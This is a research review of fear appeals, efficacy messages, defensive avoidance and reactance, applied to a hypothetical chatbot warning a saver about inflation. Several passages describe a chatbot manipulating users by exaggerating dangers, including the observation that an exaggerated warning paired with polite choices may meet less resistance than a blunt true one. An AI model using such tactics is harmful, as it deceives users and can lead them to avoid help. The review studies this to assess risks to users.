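| Denied it | 0.23 (17) | 0.09 (10) |

Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they assured people that the recommended action works (response efficacy). If 10% of people would choose an option anyway, about 17% would choose it after a message with this assurance, compared with about 13% after a message without it. Messages that assured people they were able to take the action (self-efficacy) did no better than messages that left this out. Bigsby and Albarracín concluded that fear appeals should always include response efficacy, but that self-efficacy may not be necessary.

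The finding on response efficacy is fairly solid, but the size of the difference depends on the analysis. The averages differ by 0.17, but the difference was 0.49 (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.71) in a regression that adjusted for topic and for the other efficacy information.

The finding on self-efficacy is much weaker than it looks. In the same regression, an assurance of ability added 0.11, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.50. This interval is compatible with no benefit or with a benefit as large as the one for response efficacy. The data could hardly have isolated the effect of self-efficacy, because 37 of the 44 comparisons with an assurance of ability also had an assurance that the action works. Only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy.

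A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, summarised by Bigsby and Albarracín, provides some evidence on the other side. It covered interventions that changed how people saw a risk, including some that were not fear appeals. Those that raised only response efficacy had an advantage of 0.38 over those that did not, and those that raised both kinds of efficacy had an advantage of 0.98 over those that raised neither. Sheeran and colleagues grouped interventions by whether they had increased people's sense of efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín grouped messages by their wording, so "It'll be easy, don't worry" counts as an assurance of ability whether or not anyone believes it. Feeling capable may therefore matter a good deal even if reassuring wording does not.

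Frightening messages that denied response efficacy, telling people the remedy doesn't work, had an average effect of 0.23, slightly above those that left it out. This is surprising because Witte's model predicts that such messages should be the worst possible combination. In the eight comparisons where the message denied both kinds of efficacy, the effect was 0.17. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may have written their frightening messages more persuasively in other respects, or that any mention of efficacy prompts people to think about what they could do. They also caution that few studies have tested messages that deny efficacy, probably because researchers consider it unethical to undermine people's confidence in a remedy. These averages are modest evidence against the strong hypothesis.

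### What an efficacy statement adds to a frightening message

Bigsby and Albarracín also analyzed a smaller set of experiments that had varied both fear and efficacy, with 19 comparisons from 15 manuscripts and 2,166 people. Among people who saw the more frightening message, they compared those who also received an assurance of efficacy with those who received none or a denial. The average difference was 0.79. It was 0.73 when the message varied only response efficacy and 0.81 when it varied both kinds of efficacy, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

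Everyone in this analysis saw a frightening message, so the 0.79 measures what the assurance added. It doesn't measure what the fear added, or the overall effect of a well-designed fear appeal. It is close to the comparable figure from Peters and colleagues, which is 0.71 for efficacy under high threat. If 10% of people acted after a frightening message that offered no way out, a d of 0.79 would mean that about 32% acted after one that did.

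A calm message with the same assurance might work just as well. Bigsby and Albarracín describe a 2008 experiment by Nabi and colleagues in which every message contained efficacy information and only some added fear. Men who thought they knew a lot about the subject were more persuaded by the efficacy information alone than by either a weak or a strong fear appeal. Women who thought they knew a lot responded about the same to the fear appeals and the efficacy-only message. In the factorial studies, however, threat did add to the effect when efficacy was high. The saver who hears about an inflation-linked account may respond mainly to the account, and the frightening part of the reply may help a little, make no difference or make the reply less persuasive.

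### Why the meta-analyses disagree

The meta-analyses consistently find that efficacy makes a frightening message more effective, but their estimates of the message's effect without efficacy differ. The factorial studies that measured behaviour give a negative estimate, while the larger pools of studies give small positive ones.

Part of the disagreement comes from how few factorial studies exist. Peters and colleagues had six, and in a pool that small one or two unusual experiments can change the sign of the average. The larger pools are more stable, but they compare messages from different experiments, on different topics and with different audiences. They are also not independent. Bigsby and Albarracín started from the list that Tannenbaum and colleagues, including Albarracín, had compiled, and their own search added only 15 comparisons.

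The two larger analyses differ on how much the results vary. Bigsby and Albarracín report an I² of 23% and conclude that most of the variation is sampling error, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues found about 85%. The 23% seems to come from a model whose weights already allow for differences between studies, which makes the remaining variation look small. This probably explains the difference, so the lower figure is not good evidence that fear appeals have become predictable.

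Results also depend on whether studies measure intentions or behaviour. In their interview study *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2014) note that medium-to-large changes in intention usually produce only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. They expect the gap to be especially wide for threats without efficacy, because a frightened person can sincerely resolve to change and then find no way to do it. The breakdown by outcome is consistent with this, since messages without an efficacy statement had an effect of 0.27 on intentions and 0.14 on behaviour. A pooled effect based largely on intentions will therefore overstate how well fear without a way out changes behaviour.

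The meta-analyses also differed in how they treated low efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín say that earlier ones did not separate messages that denied efficacy from messages that left it out. Leaving it out may do little harm, because people then fall back on what they already believe. Most savers know that other accounts exist and that they could open one, so a reply that mentions only inflation may still find them confident that they can act. The same reply could leave a person who has never used online banking feeling helpless. An average over both groups would show a weak positive effect, even if the message backfired for people new to online banking.

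Existing beliefs can also make an experiment uninformative. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment in which about 370 people read news articles that varied in threat and efficacy. The efficacy text slightly raised people's confidence in their ability to follow the measures, but did not change their belief that the measures worked. The more threatening article raised perceived threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, from 16.5 to 16.9. Intentions were practically identical, at 58.0 after the more threatening article and 58.1 after the other. The experiment is a weak test of any of the theories, because the articles barely changed the beliefs that were supposed to change intentions.

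Moussaoui and colleagues tested a real online health course from the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation on 230 people in Mexico and Chile with at least one unhealthy habit. The original course showed videos about the consequences of smoking, drinking, poor diet and inactivity. Two new versions also covered the benefits of changing and gave practical advice, such as how to judge a serving of vegetables or do a squat. One version put this material before the videos, and the other put it after. There were no significant differences between the three versions, although people who felt more capable of changing, and surer that it would help, were more likely to intend to change.

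With 67 to 84 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two versions was about ±0.33. The experiment could easily have missed an advantage of 0.17, the gap between Bigsby and Albarracín's two averages for response efficacy, but it should have detected one of 0.79. Practical advice in a real course may therefore have less effect than the specially written messages in the factorial studies, at least on intentions.

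Practitioners often overestimate how easy it is to raise efficacy. For a 2014 study, Peters and colleagues interviewed 33 people involved in Dutch health campaigns, including campaign developers, politicians, scientists and advertising professionals. Many had heard that threats can fail without efficacy, but thought that naming an action was enough to prevent this. One advertising professional approved of a picture of blackened lungs on cigarette packs because smokers "can do something about it by quitting". The interviewers argued that smokers already know they could quit, but many doubt they would succeed. On this view, a chatbot that frightens someone does not offer a way out just by naming an action.

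### The dispute over "the false belief in fear appeals"

The disagreement became a public argument when Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) published *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence: The false belief in fear appeals*. They wrote that confronting people with the consequences of their behaviour changes that behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". People who doubt that they can cope react defensively.

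Frightening pictures on cigarette packs were the main example. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, restates the argument that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals change health behaviour in people without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both claims are right, the pictures frighten people who Witte's model predicts will respond badly.

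Seven commentaries followed within months. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, a later study of an injury prevention programme, the critics accused Kok and colleagues of taking a one-sided view of the literature.

Brewer and colleagues had the strongest evidence against the claim that fear backfires when the message offers no way out. They ran a randomised trial with 2,149 adult smokers in two American cities. For four weeks, the smokers' packs carried either new warnings with pictures or the text warnings that the United States had used for 30 years. The packs had no quitline number or other efficacy message. Smokers with the pictures were still more likely to forgo cigarettes, to try to quit and to stop for a week or more. If the claim were true of smokers in general, this trial should have shown a backfire.

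Kok and colleagues had already discounted other favourable studies of pack warnings because those studies ignored smokers' self-efficacy, and the same objection applies to this trial. It compared pictures with text, so the average gain could have come from smokers who already believed they could quit, while others reacted badly. Brewer and colleagues did find that the pictures slightly increased smokers' confidence that they could quit. That makes widespread helplessness unlikely, but it doesn't show how the least confident smokers responded.

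The trial also differs from most experiments, which show people a message once, when they have no chance to act on it. Someone who smoked a pack a day saw the warning about 600 times, each time with a cigarette within reach. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be a special case, and add that such pictures increase fear, disgust and sadness without changing how risky people think smoking is. This is hard to reconcile with Rogers's and Witte's theories, which both start with people's judgement of the risk.

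Brewer and colleagues went further and wrote that the two meta-analyses demonstrate that fear appeals without efficacy statements "do not backfire". The evidence doesn't establish this, because the negative estimates from the factorial studies are too imprecise to rule out a backfire. Kok and colleagues would also overstate the evidence if they treated those imprecise estimates as proof of harm.

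The two sides were partly answering different questions. Brewer and colleagues wanted to know whether a frightening picture works better than the existing text. Their question was practical because a 2012 lawsuit that blocked the American warnings had focused partly on the quitline number, and future packs might have to leave it out. Kok and colleagues wanted to know what kind of message makes the best use of the space. A picture could work better than an old text warning and still be worse than a message that helps people quit.

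By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that frightening messages have at best small effects on people with low efficacy, unless something else raises their efficacy. They still disagreed about whether the effect is small, zero or negative. An experiment would need about 330 people across its two low-efficacy groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a backfire of −0.31, and about 1,600 to detect one of −0.14.

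## How people resist frightening messages

A saver who doesn't want to act on a chatbot's frightening reply about inflation may stop thinking about the subject (defensive avoidance) or get annoyed and argue back (reactance). Avoidance usually leaves the money where it was, but reactance can push the saver towards the opposite of what the chatbot recommends.

| | Defensive avoidance | Reactance |
|---|---|---|
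| What sets it off | A danger that feels unbearable or impossible to fix | Pressure on the freedom to choose |
| Main feeling | Fear | Anger |
| What the saver might do | Change the subject, close the chat, leave bank statements unopened | Argue, distrust the chatbot, keep the money in cash to make a point |
| What should reduce it | A remedy that works | A real choice |

### The dental hygiene experiment

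The classic evidence for defensive avoidance is an experiment in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (Janis and Feshbach, 1953). Janis and Feshbach divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into four groups. Three groups each heard a different version of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, with the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version emphasised pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate version described the same dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them. The fourth group heard a talk about the human eye (Boster and Mongeau, 1984, *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*). All the students answered questionnaires a week before the lecture, immediately after it and a week later.

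Students who heard the minimal lecture followed the advice most, while those who heard the strong one did not significantly change their dental habits. The strong group rated their lecture as more interesting and of higher quality, but disliked it more and complained more about its content. A week later the experimenters presented arguments against the lecture's main theme, and the minimal group resisted them best.

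Janis and Feshbach suggested that the strong lecture left students tense and that, because the advice did not fully relieve this tension, they became motivated to ignore or play down the danger. Another explanation also fits the results. Boster and Mongeau describe a proposal by Beck and Frankel (1981) that frightening messages fail because they depict a danger people cannot control. On that account, students who heard about terrible diseases may have doubted that a toothbrush would protect them.

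The strong lecture is often cited as a warning against fear, but it did not backfire.

Later experiments often found the opposite, though *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* reports that several replications succeeded. In one of those, however, the experimenters could not vary how afraid Air Force recruits were about their teeth. The paper also describes a study in which Leventhal and colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to get tetanus shots with a very frightening appeal than with a moderate one. Insko and colleagues likewise found high fear worked better than low fear.

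Chu (1966), in *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, reproduced half of the original result. Chu measured how many of 1,204 schoolchildren, most of whom had heard talks about the danger of roundworms, wanted to take a drug against them. More children wanted the drug when the talk described a greater or more likely loss, but the milder talks held up better against opposing arguments.

A 1973 thesis, *Effects of feedback and persuasive communications on dental hygiene behavior*, returned to dental hygiene with a better measure, a chemical test of how well people had brushed. Junior-high-school students watched either an optimistic or a frightening film and were tested up to ten weeks later. The optimistic film did not have the predicted advantage. Repeated testing seemed to improve brushing by itself, which is a reason for caution about any study in which people are repeatedly asked about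 a habit.

Janis and Feshbach's main finding therefore does not hold in general, and the positive average effect reported by Tannenbaum and colleagues is further evidence against it. The finding about opposing arguments has more support, because two experiments on different topics had consistent results. If a chatbot frightens a saver into moving money, a sceptical friend may find it easier to change the saver's mind than if the chatbot had explained the move calmly.

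### How avoidance affects compliance

Janis and Feshbach's three lectures taught the facts equally well, which counts against some early theorists' view that frightened people stop listening and miss the advice. If avoidance explains why the most frightening lecture failed, it must have happened mostly afterwards, when the students could stop thinking about their teeth.

Dwelling on a danger can also keep people from thinking about how to avoid it. Keller and Block (1995), in *Increasing the Persuasiveness of Fear Appeals*, gave 97 smokers messages about quitting. Their results supported the idea that mild messages fail because people think too little about the harm, while very frightening ones fail because thinking about the harm interferes with thinking about the solution. A saver in this state might ask the chatbot repeated questions about hyperinflation, which would look like engagement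 in a transcript, but never compare accounts.

Moussaoui and colleagues measured three kinds of defence in their test of the Red Cross health course. Suppression meant not wanting to think about the risks. Reappraisal meant finding reasons to worry less, such as knowing people with bad habits who had lived long lives. Denial meant rejecting the information, for example as exaggerated. Only suppression was associated with a weaker intention to change. People who felt more able to cope used less suppression and reappraisal, as Witte's model would predict, but more denial, which the model does not explain.

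Allen and Witte (2004) give the best estimate of how much defensive reactions matter in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, the French version of their earlier meta-analysis. Stronger fear appeals increased defensive reactions (r = 0.20) slightly more than they shifted attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) or behaviour (0.15) in the recommended direction. People who reacted more defensively complied less (r = −0.18).

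Multiplying correlations along a causal chain gives a rough idea of the cost:

effect of fear on defence × effect of defence on compliance = 0.20 × (−0.18) ≈ −0.04

If the second correlation is entirely causal, defensive reactions reduce the effect of a frightening message by about 0.04, from about 0.15–0.19 to 0.11–0.15. That is a loss of roughly a fifth to a quarter, far too little to make the average message backfire. Allen and Witte counted avoidance, denial and reactance together, so the figure doesn't show which of them reduces the effect.

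The correlation may not be entirely causal either. Moussaoui and colleagues describe an experiment by Blondé and Girandola in which a very frightening message turned people against a risky behaviour but made them more likely to think their own risk was lower than other people's. The increase in this defensive optimism statistically accounted for the change in attitude, so people can apparently be defensive and persuaded at the same time.

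### Reactance and how psychologists measure it

Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, explains that the theory starts from the freedoms people believe they have, including the freedom to hold an opinion. When something threatens one of these freedoms, people become motivated to restore it, and they are more motivated the more they value it.

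People can restore a freedom directly by doing the forbidden thing or refusing the recommended one, as when someone drinks after seeing an anti-drinking message. They can also restore it indirectly, such as by liking the forbidden option more, criticising the source or denying that the danger exists. The saver might therefore keep the money in cash, or move it but never trust the chatbot again. An evaluator who looked only at the money would miss that loss of trust.

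Brehm thought that reactance could not be measured directly, so researchers often used it to explain why a message failed without independent evidence that it had occurred. In 2005 Dillard and Shen proposed a measure and tested it in two parallel studies, using messages that encouraged students to floss in one and to drink less in the other.

Dillard and Shen measured reactance in two ways. Participants rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel. They also wrote down their thoughts while reading, and coders counted the negative thoughts about the message. Dillard and Shen compared four models, which treated reactance as anger alone, counter-arguing alone, both acting separately, or both combined into one reaction. The combined model fitted best, and it fully accounted for the effect of the threat to freedom on attitudes and intentions. Rains (2013)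 reached the same conclusion in a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people.

A good fit doesn't prove that the measure captures only reactance. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* found that personal insults and poor arguments also produced anger and negative thoughts that combined in the same way. Reynolds-Tylus makes a similar point about irrelevant annoyances such as bad grammar. Researchers therefore advise first asking whether people felt the message was trying to make a decision for them. An angry user in a chatbot transcript may likewise be objecting to pressure or just to a bad answer.

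### "You must" and "the choice is yours"

Experimenters usually provoke reactance with controlling language. One group reads a message with phrases such as "you must" or "it is impossible to deny", and the other reads similar advice with words such as "could" or "consider".

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Controlling language increased anger (r = 0.21), negative thoughts (0.17) and reactance overall (0.20). People who were angrier were less persuaded (r = −0.23), as were those with more negative thoughts (−0.18).

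The same multiplication as before gives an effect of 0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05 through anger, or 0.17 × (−0.18) ≈ −0.03 through negative thoughts. These effects overlap, so adding them would count part of the effect twice. An r of −0.05 is a d of about −0.10. If 10% of people would take an option after a politely worded message, about 8.5% would take it after a commanding one. This drop is again an upper estimate, because people who already disagreed with a message would probably also be angrier about it.

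Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, found the same general pattern in 35 health studies with 10,658 participants, though results varied a lot between studies. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak. The number of controlling features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so counting pushy phrases in a chatbot's reply would be a poor way to estimate reactance.

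Sometimes the effect is much larger. *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure* describes a recycling experiment with 143 people. Those who read a highly controlling message had less favorable attitudes toward recycling and weaker intentions to recycle than the control group. This is one small study, but it shows that pressure can be enough to turn people against a harmless recommendation.

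On average, hearing about a loss seems to provoke people less than hearing an order. Loss-framed messages describe what people lose by not acting, as fear appeals do, while gain-framed messages describe what they gain by acting. The meta-analysis *Message effects on psychological reactance* found practically no difference in reactance between the two (r = −0.02 across 12 results). Individual studies disagree. In *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015), for example, loss framing raised reactance among 814 participants.

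Reynolds-Tylus describes two experiments by Xu (2015) that come closer to fear appeals. Xu varied how dramatic advertisements against smoking and drink-driving were and how controlling their language was. People rated the dramatic advertisements without controlling language as the most effective, and the dramatic ones with controlling language made them angriest. If this applies to chatbots, a vivid warning followed by "you might want to look at other accounts" should work better than the same warning followed by "you must move your money today". However, people may rate a message as effective without acting on it.

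Some experimenters have tried to reduce the pressure people feel from a message by ending it with a reminder such as "The choice is yours." Miller and colleagues (2007) found that this made a message about exercise feel less threatening to students' freedom. Bessarabova and colleagues (2017) found the same for a controlling message about recycling, but not for a mild one, which put little pressure on people to begin with. Quick and colleagues (2015) found no benefit in radio advertisements about organ donation. Their reminder had fewer than ten words, whereas earlier ones had more than fifty, so it may have been too short for listeners to notice.

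Offering a real choice looks more dependable. In *Antecedents to psychological reactance*, some participants read one recommendation for preventing or detecting skin cancer, while others could choose between two. Having a choice reduced reactance, most of all when the language was controlling. Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues (2019) found a similar benefit when they let people choose among five ways to save energy or water instead of telling them to do all five.

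These techniques are useful to both honest advisers and manipulators. A chatbot that exaggerates a danger and then politely offers two ways to avoid it may meet less resistance than one that gives a true warning bluntly.

### What makes resistance stronger

People resist more when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a handbook chapter, cites work from 1970 and 1998 in which perceiving an intent to persuade increased opposition. Reynolds-Tylus describes a study by Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010) in which students watched either a television drama or a factual programme about teenage pregnancy. Those who saw the drama perceived less intent to persuade. Students who perceived more intent reported more reactance, and those with more reactance had weaker intentions to practise safer sex, both immediately and two weeks later.

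This implies that resistance protects people best against obvious manipulation. Users who notice an attempt to frighten them may hold more firmly to their original view, but they have no reason to resist what they take to be neutral information. People probably get angrier when they think someone is trying to manipulate them than when they think someone is trying to persuade them, but these studies measured persuasion in general.

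Tactics other than fear can also make people angry. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) found in eight studies that guilt appeals made people angry as well as guilty (r = 0.24 for anger). DeepMind's list of manipulative cues includes both guilt and fear, so if a chatbot uses both and the user rebels, fear may not be the cause.

Distrust of the source should also increase resistance, though there is less evidence for this. *Fear Appeals* describes an experiment on fallout shelters in which the frightening version contained 13 statements about injury or death to the listener's spouse or children. The speaker was either a professor of nuclear research or a high-school student who had written a term paper. The experimenters expected strong fear to work better for the professor and mild fear to work better for the student. Research from the 1960s, which Simpson (2017) reviews in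 *Appeal to fear in health care*, found that highly credible sources changed attitudes more immediately. That supports a general advantage for trusted sources, but doesn't show that distrust makes fear in particular backfire. People differ in how knowledgeable they think chatbots are, so the same frightening reply could affect them quite differently.

People defend the freedoms they value, so those committed to a habit are more likely to resist advice against it. In Keller's 1999 experiment, the women who moved away from the advice were those who did not already use condoms regularly. Personality may also contribute to resistance. Reynolds-Tylus reports that people prone to reactance are more likely to smoke and to take sexual risks, so campaigns against these habits address many of the people most inclined to resist them.

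When a frightening message offers no workable action, people mainly respond by avoiding it. Allen and Witte found that people reacted more defensively when a message conveyed less efficacy (r = −0.11). Offering an action can increase reactance, though. "Open this account today" gives the frightened saver something clear to do, but it is also an order. Describing two suitable accounts and letting the saver decide should reduce both avoidance and reactance.

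### Whether forewarning protects people

If people resist a message more when they think it is meant to persuade them, telling users in advance that a chatbot will try to persuade them should increase their resistance. That could protect them from a manipulative chatbot, but it could also make them dismiss an honest warning about a real danger.

Forewarning can also be used to reduce resistance. Richards and Banas (2015) told people that the message they were about to read might make them feel their freedom was under threat. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines, though here it is meant to reduce readers' anger at the message. People who received the forewarning felt less pressure and less reactance. Reynolds-Tylus reports that one experiment in a later paper by Richards and colleagues (2017) failed to reproduce this result, and that a second found a benefit only when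 the message used little controlling language.

The wording of a safety notice could therefore matter a great deal. "This assistant may try to influence your decision" draws attention to the assistant's intent to persuade, while "Some of this advice may feel pushy" prepares users to tolerate pressure and might make them easier to persuade. Neither line of research tested whether people can tell exaggerated dangers from real ones, which chatbot users would need to do.

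### How forced exposure biases the results

In daily life, the easiest way to resist a frightening message is to leave or stop reading. Laboratory studies can hardly measure this, because experimenters make people read or watch to the end. Students cannot easily walk out of a lecture, and paid online participants must finish to get their money. Researchers can still measure reactance with a questionnaire after the message, but they miss much of defensive avoidance.

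Moussaoui and colleagues left avoidance out of their questionnaire because it is difficult to measure in an online survey. Of the 377 people who started, 299 answered every question. The team then excluded 45 who had spent less than five seconds on pages containing text or videos. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it may also remove people who were avoiding a frightening video. After further exclusions, the analysis covered 61% of those who had started. Most of the others may have been lost for reasons unrelated to fear, such as boredom or missing answers, but there is no way to tell from the data which ones were frightened away.

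A simple calculation shows which way forced exposure biases the results. Let q be the share of people who would leave a frightening message if they could. Let d₁ be the message's effect on these people when they have to finish it, and d₂ the effect on them of leaving early. Then:

laboratory effect − everyday effect = q × (d₁ − d₂)

Suppose that 30% of people would leave, that the message would have the average effect of 0.29 on them if they stayed, and that leaving has no effect on them. The laboratory effect is then too high by 0.3 × 0.29 ≈ 0.09, and the everyday effect is about 0.20. If leaving also makes people avoid the subject later, so that d₂ is −0.2, the everyday effect falls to about 0.14.

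Laboratory studies instead underestimate the everyday effect if the people who would leave are those the message would antagonise. With a d₁ of −0.2 and a d₂ of zero, the everyday effect would be 0.35, higher than in the laboratory. Being unable to leave may annoy people, which would also make laboratory effects too low.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no group of samples in which fear appeals clearly had a negative effect, so d₁ is probably positive for most people who would leave, but smaller than for those who would stay. The pooled figure of 0.29 is therefore probably too high, on average, for messages that people can escape. The size of the overstatement depends on q, which these experiments did not measure.

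Chatbot users can leave at any moment, but they have usually asked a question and want the answer. The share who leave may therefore be lower than for an unwanted advertisement, at least after the first frightening reply. An angry user may also resist by staying to argue.

### When resistance harms the person who resists

A chatbot's failed attempt to manipulate someone through fear can still harm them, because people who avoid a frightening subject also avoid the help and information that go with it. Simpson cites research suggesting that extreme fear may lead people to deny their risk of cancer and may even result in more smoking. A person whom a chatbot has frightened with an exaggerated account of a symptom may put off seeing a doctor, and a frightened saver may stop opening letters from the bank, including one about a better interest rate.

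Reactance can be just as indiscriminate, because people are reacting to pressure, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Someone who refuses a flu vaccination to resist a pushy message also gives up protection against flu. A saver who catches a chatbot exaggerating inflation may conclude that inflation doesn't matter. Both would count as unpersuaded in the chatbot's success rate, although each could be worse off than if they had never seen the message.

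## Large trials and field studies that measured behaviour

A saver may accept a chatbot's warning about inflation and still leave the money where it is. Most fear appeal experiments would not detect this, because they measured what people thought or planned rather than what they did. Only 70 of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis had data on behaviour. Several much larger studies have since tested frightening messages, and some of these studies measured behaviour.

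### How much behaviour follows a change in intention

People who intend to do something are much more likely to do it than people who don't. In McDermott (2016), the average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53. But a correlation can't show how much people's behaviour would change if a message changed their intentions, because people with firm intentions may also have more practice, money or free time.

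Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control group. In each one, the treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions, and researchers then compared the two groups' later behaviour. Intentions rose by d = 0.66 on average and behaviour by d = 0.36, a little over half as much. If, without any message, 10% of savers would plan to move their money and 10% would move it, changes of this size would raise the share who plan to about 27% and the share who act to about 18%.

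If the same ratio holds for fear appeals, Tannenbaum's average effect of 0.31 on intentions implies an effect of about 0.17 on behaviour, enough to raise the share of people who act from 10% to 13%. Tannenbaum's average effect on behaviour was higher, at 0.27, perhaps because many of those studies relied on people's own reports of what they did.

The ratio is only a rough guide. Webb and Sheeran included only experiments that significantly raised intentions, and small experiments reach significance partly by chance. The figure of 0.66 is therefore probably too high, and the true ratio somewhat above a half. However, McDermott finds the experimental evidence less convincing than the correlations and cites a later meta-analysis with contrasting results.

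Habit is one reason that knowing about a danger doesn't always change behaviour. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* cites a survey in which more than 90% of college students said they had texted while driving, although drivers generally know it is dangerous. In the paper's experiment, with 100 students, a one-minute video of a crash weakened students' intentions to text while driving and made them more willing to wait before texting on imaginary journeys. The experiment did not measure how they drove afterwards.

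### Fear that rose while plans stayed the same

Sometimes a frightening message doesn't even change what people intend to do. Dorison, Coles and colleagues tested two wordings of the same health advice on 15,929 people in 84 countries between April and September 2020 (*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*, 2022). Everyone read four recommendations, such as wearing a mask and staying at home. One group read that by following them "you can protect yourself and others", and the other read that by not following them "you can endanger yourself and others".

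Loss framing is similar to a fear appeal but not identical. Both groups read about the same virus and remedies, and only the emphasis differed. The experiment therefore compares alarming wording with calmer wording, and can't show the effect of a frightening warning compared with no warning.

The loss-framed version made people more anxious (d = 0.25, confidence interval 0.21 to 0.29). This increase was nearly one and a half times the difference in anxiety between people who reported personal exposure to COVID-19 and people who did not. The loss-framed version barely changed intentions to follow the advice (d = 0.03, −0.01 to 0.07). The study measured only one behaviour, whether people accepted an offer of more information. About 75% accepted, and the rate was 1.2 percentage points lower in the loss-framed group, a difference that could be due to chance.

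This experiment is good evidence that alarming wording adds little to advice that people already accept, but weak evidence about messages that are much more frightening. Intentions averaged 6.47 on a seven-point scale, which left little room for improvement. Anxiety also rose by only 0.25, whereas frightening messages in the 2015 pool raised fear by 1.00 in the studies that measured it. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour in that pool was 0.29. If the effect shrinks in proportion, this rise in anxiety should produce a change of about 0.07, which is at the top of Dorison and colleagues' interval for intentions.

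Driving experiments used stronger material. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, by Carey and colleagues (2013), pooled 13 studies with 3,044 people. The messages' effect on fear was r = 0.64 (d ≈ 1.7), and their effect on driving was r = 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07; d ≈ 0.06).

The studies measured driving by what people said they would do, how fast they drove in a simulator, or how fast they chose to go in a video test. None measured driving on the road. Intentions changed as little as the other measures (r = 0.02), so frightened drivers apparently never decided to slow down, rather than deciding to and then failing to do it.

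The paper also does not clearly show that the same people became frightened and then ignored their fear. The fear result comes from four studies with 619 people, and the driving result comes from 2,425 people. These numbers add up to the full sample of 3,044, which suggests that the two results come from different participants, although the paper lists two of the studies as having measured both fear and driving.

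In five of the studies, people who derived self-esteem from their driving reported stronger intentions to take risks after a message about death. An average effect near zero could therefore include both drivers who became more careful and drivers who became less careful.

### Sharing a warning and working to plant trees

Most of these studies measured only one kind of outcome, or averaged several. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) measured four outcomes in the same people, in an experiment with 59,440 participants from 63 countries. The experiment tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action against a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

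One of the 11 was a deliberately gloomy text with pictures. It told readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Participants then rated their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share a fact about meat and dairy on social media.

The last outcome required work from participants, who could screen up to eight pages of 60 numbers each for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

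The gloomy text increased sharing by 12.1% (9.8 to 14.6), more than any other intervention. A different intervention strengthened belief the most, but by only 2.3 points out of 100. Among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, the gloomy text seemed to reduce support for climate policies. It also seemed to reduce the number of trees people planted. The control group read no warning about climate change, only the short definition that everyone saw first, so the gloomy text appears to have backfired on these last two measures.

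The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience with the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, five interventions increased planting, but the gloomy text was not one of them. The task also had more room for decreases than increases, since 53% of the control group completed all eight pages.

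Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that dwelling on the consequences of climate change may have made individual action seem futile, which would mean the text lowered response efficacy. This is plausible, but the sense of futility would have had to persist even though everyone read, just before the task, that planting trees is one of the best ways to combat climate change.

The researchers also describe a linked study in which academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as assuming no effect. Expert judgement about which frightening messages will change effortful behaviour may therefore be of very little use without a test.

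### Warnings at the moment of choice

The best evidence that a frightening message can change a behaviour that is hard to change comes from cigarette packs. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports the full results of a four-week trial that later figured in the dispute over fear appeals. Of the smokers whose packs carried pictures of the harms of smoking, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those whose packs carried only text. The odds ratio was 1.29 (1.09 to 1.54), equivalent to a d of about 0.14.

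At the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group, a difference of about one person in 53. The odds ratio was 1.53, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 2.29, so the true effect on quitting could be negligible or quite large.

These effects are modest, close to the average of 0.14 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for the general population. They are impressive mainly because quitting is so hard. The results also rely on smokers' own reports. The researchers paid smokers up to $200 for attending and put warnings on their packs at every visit but the last. Some smokers may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

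It's also unclear how much of the effect came from fear. According to *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, a later analysis of the trial found that smokers gave the pictures more attention and talked about them more, but almost none of their beliefs or attitudes changed. The pictures covered the top half of the front and back of the pack, while the text was on the side, so the picture warnings were much more noticeable as well as more frightening.

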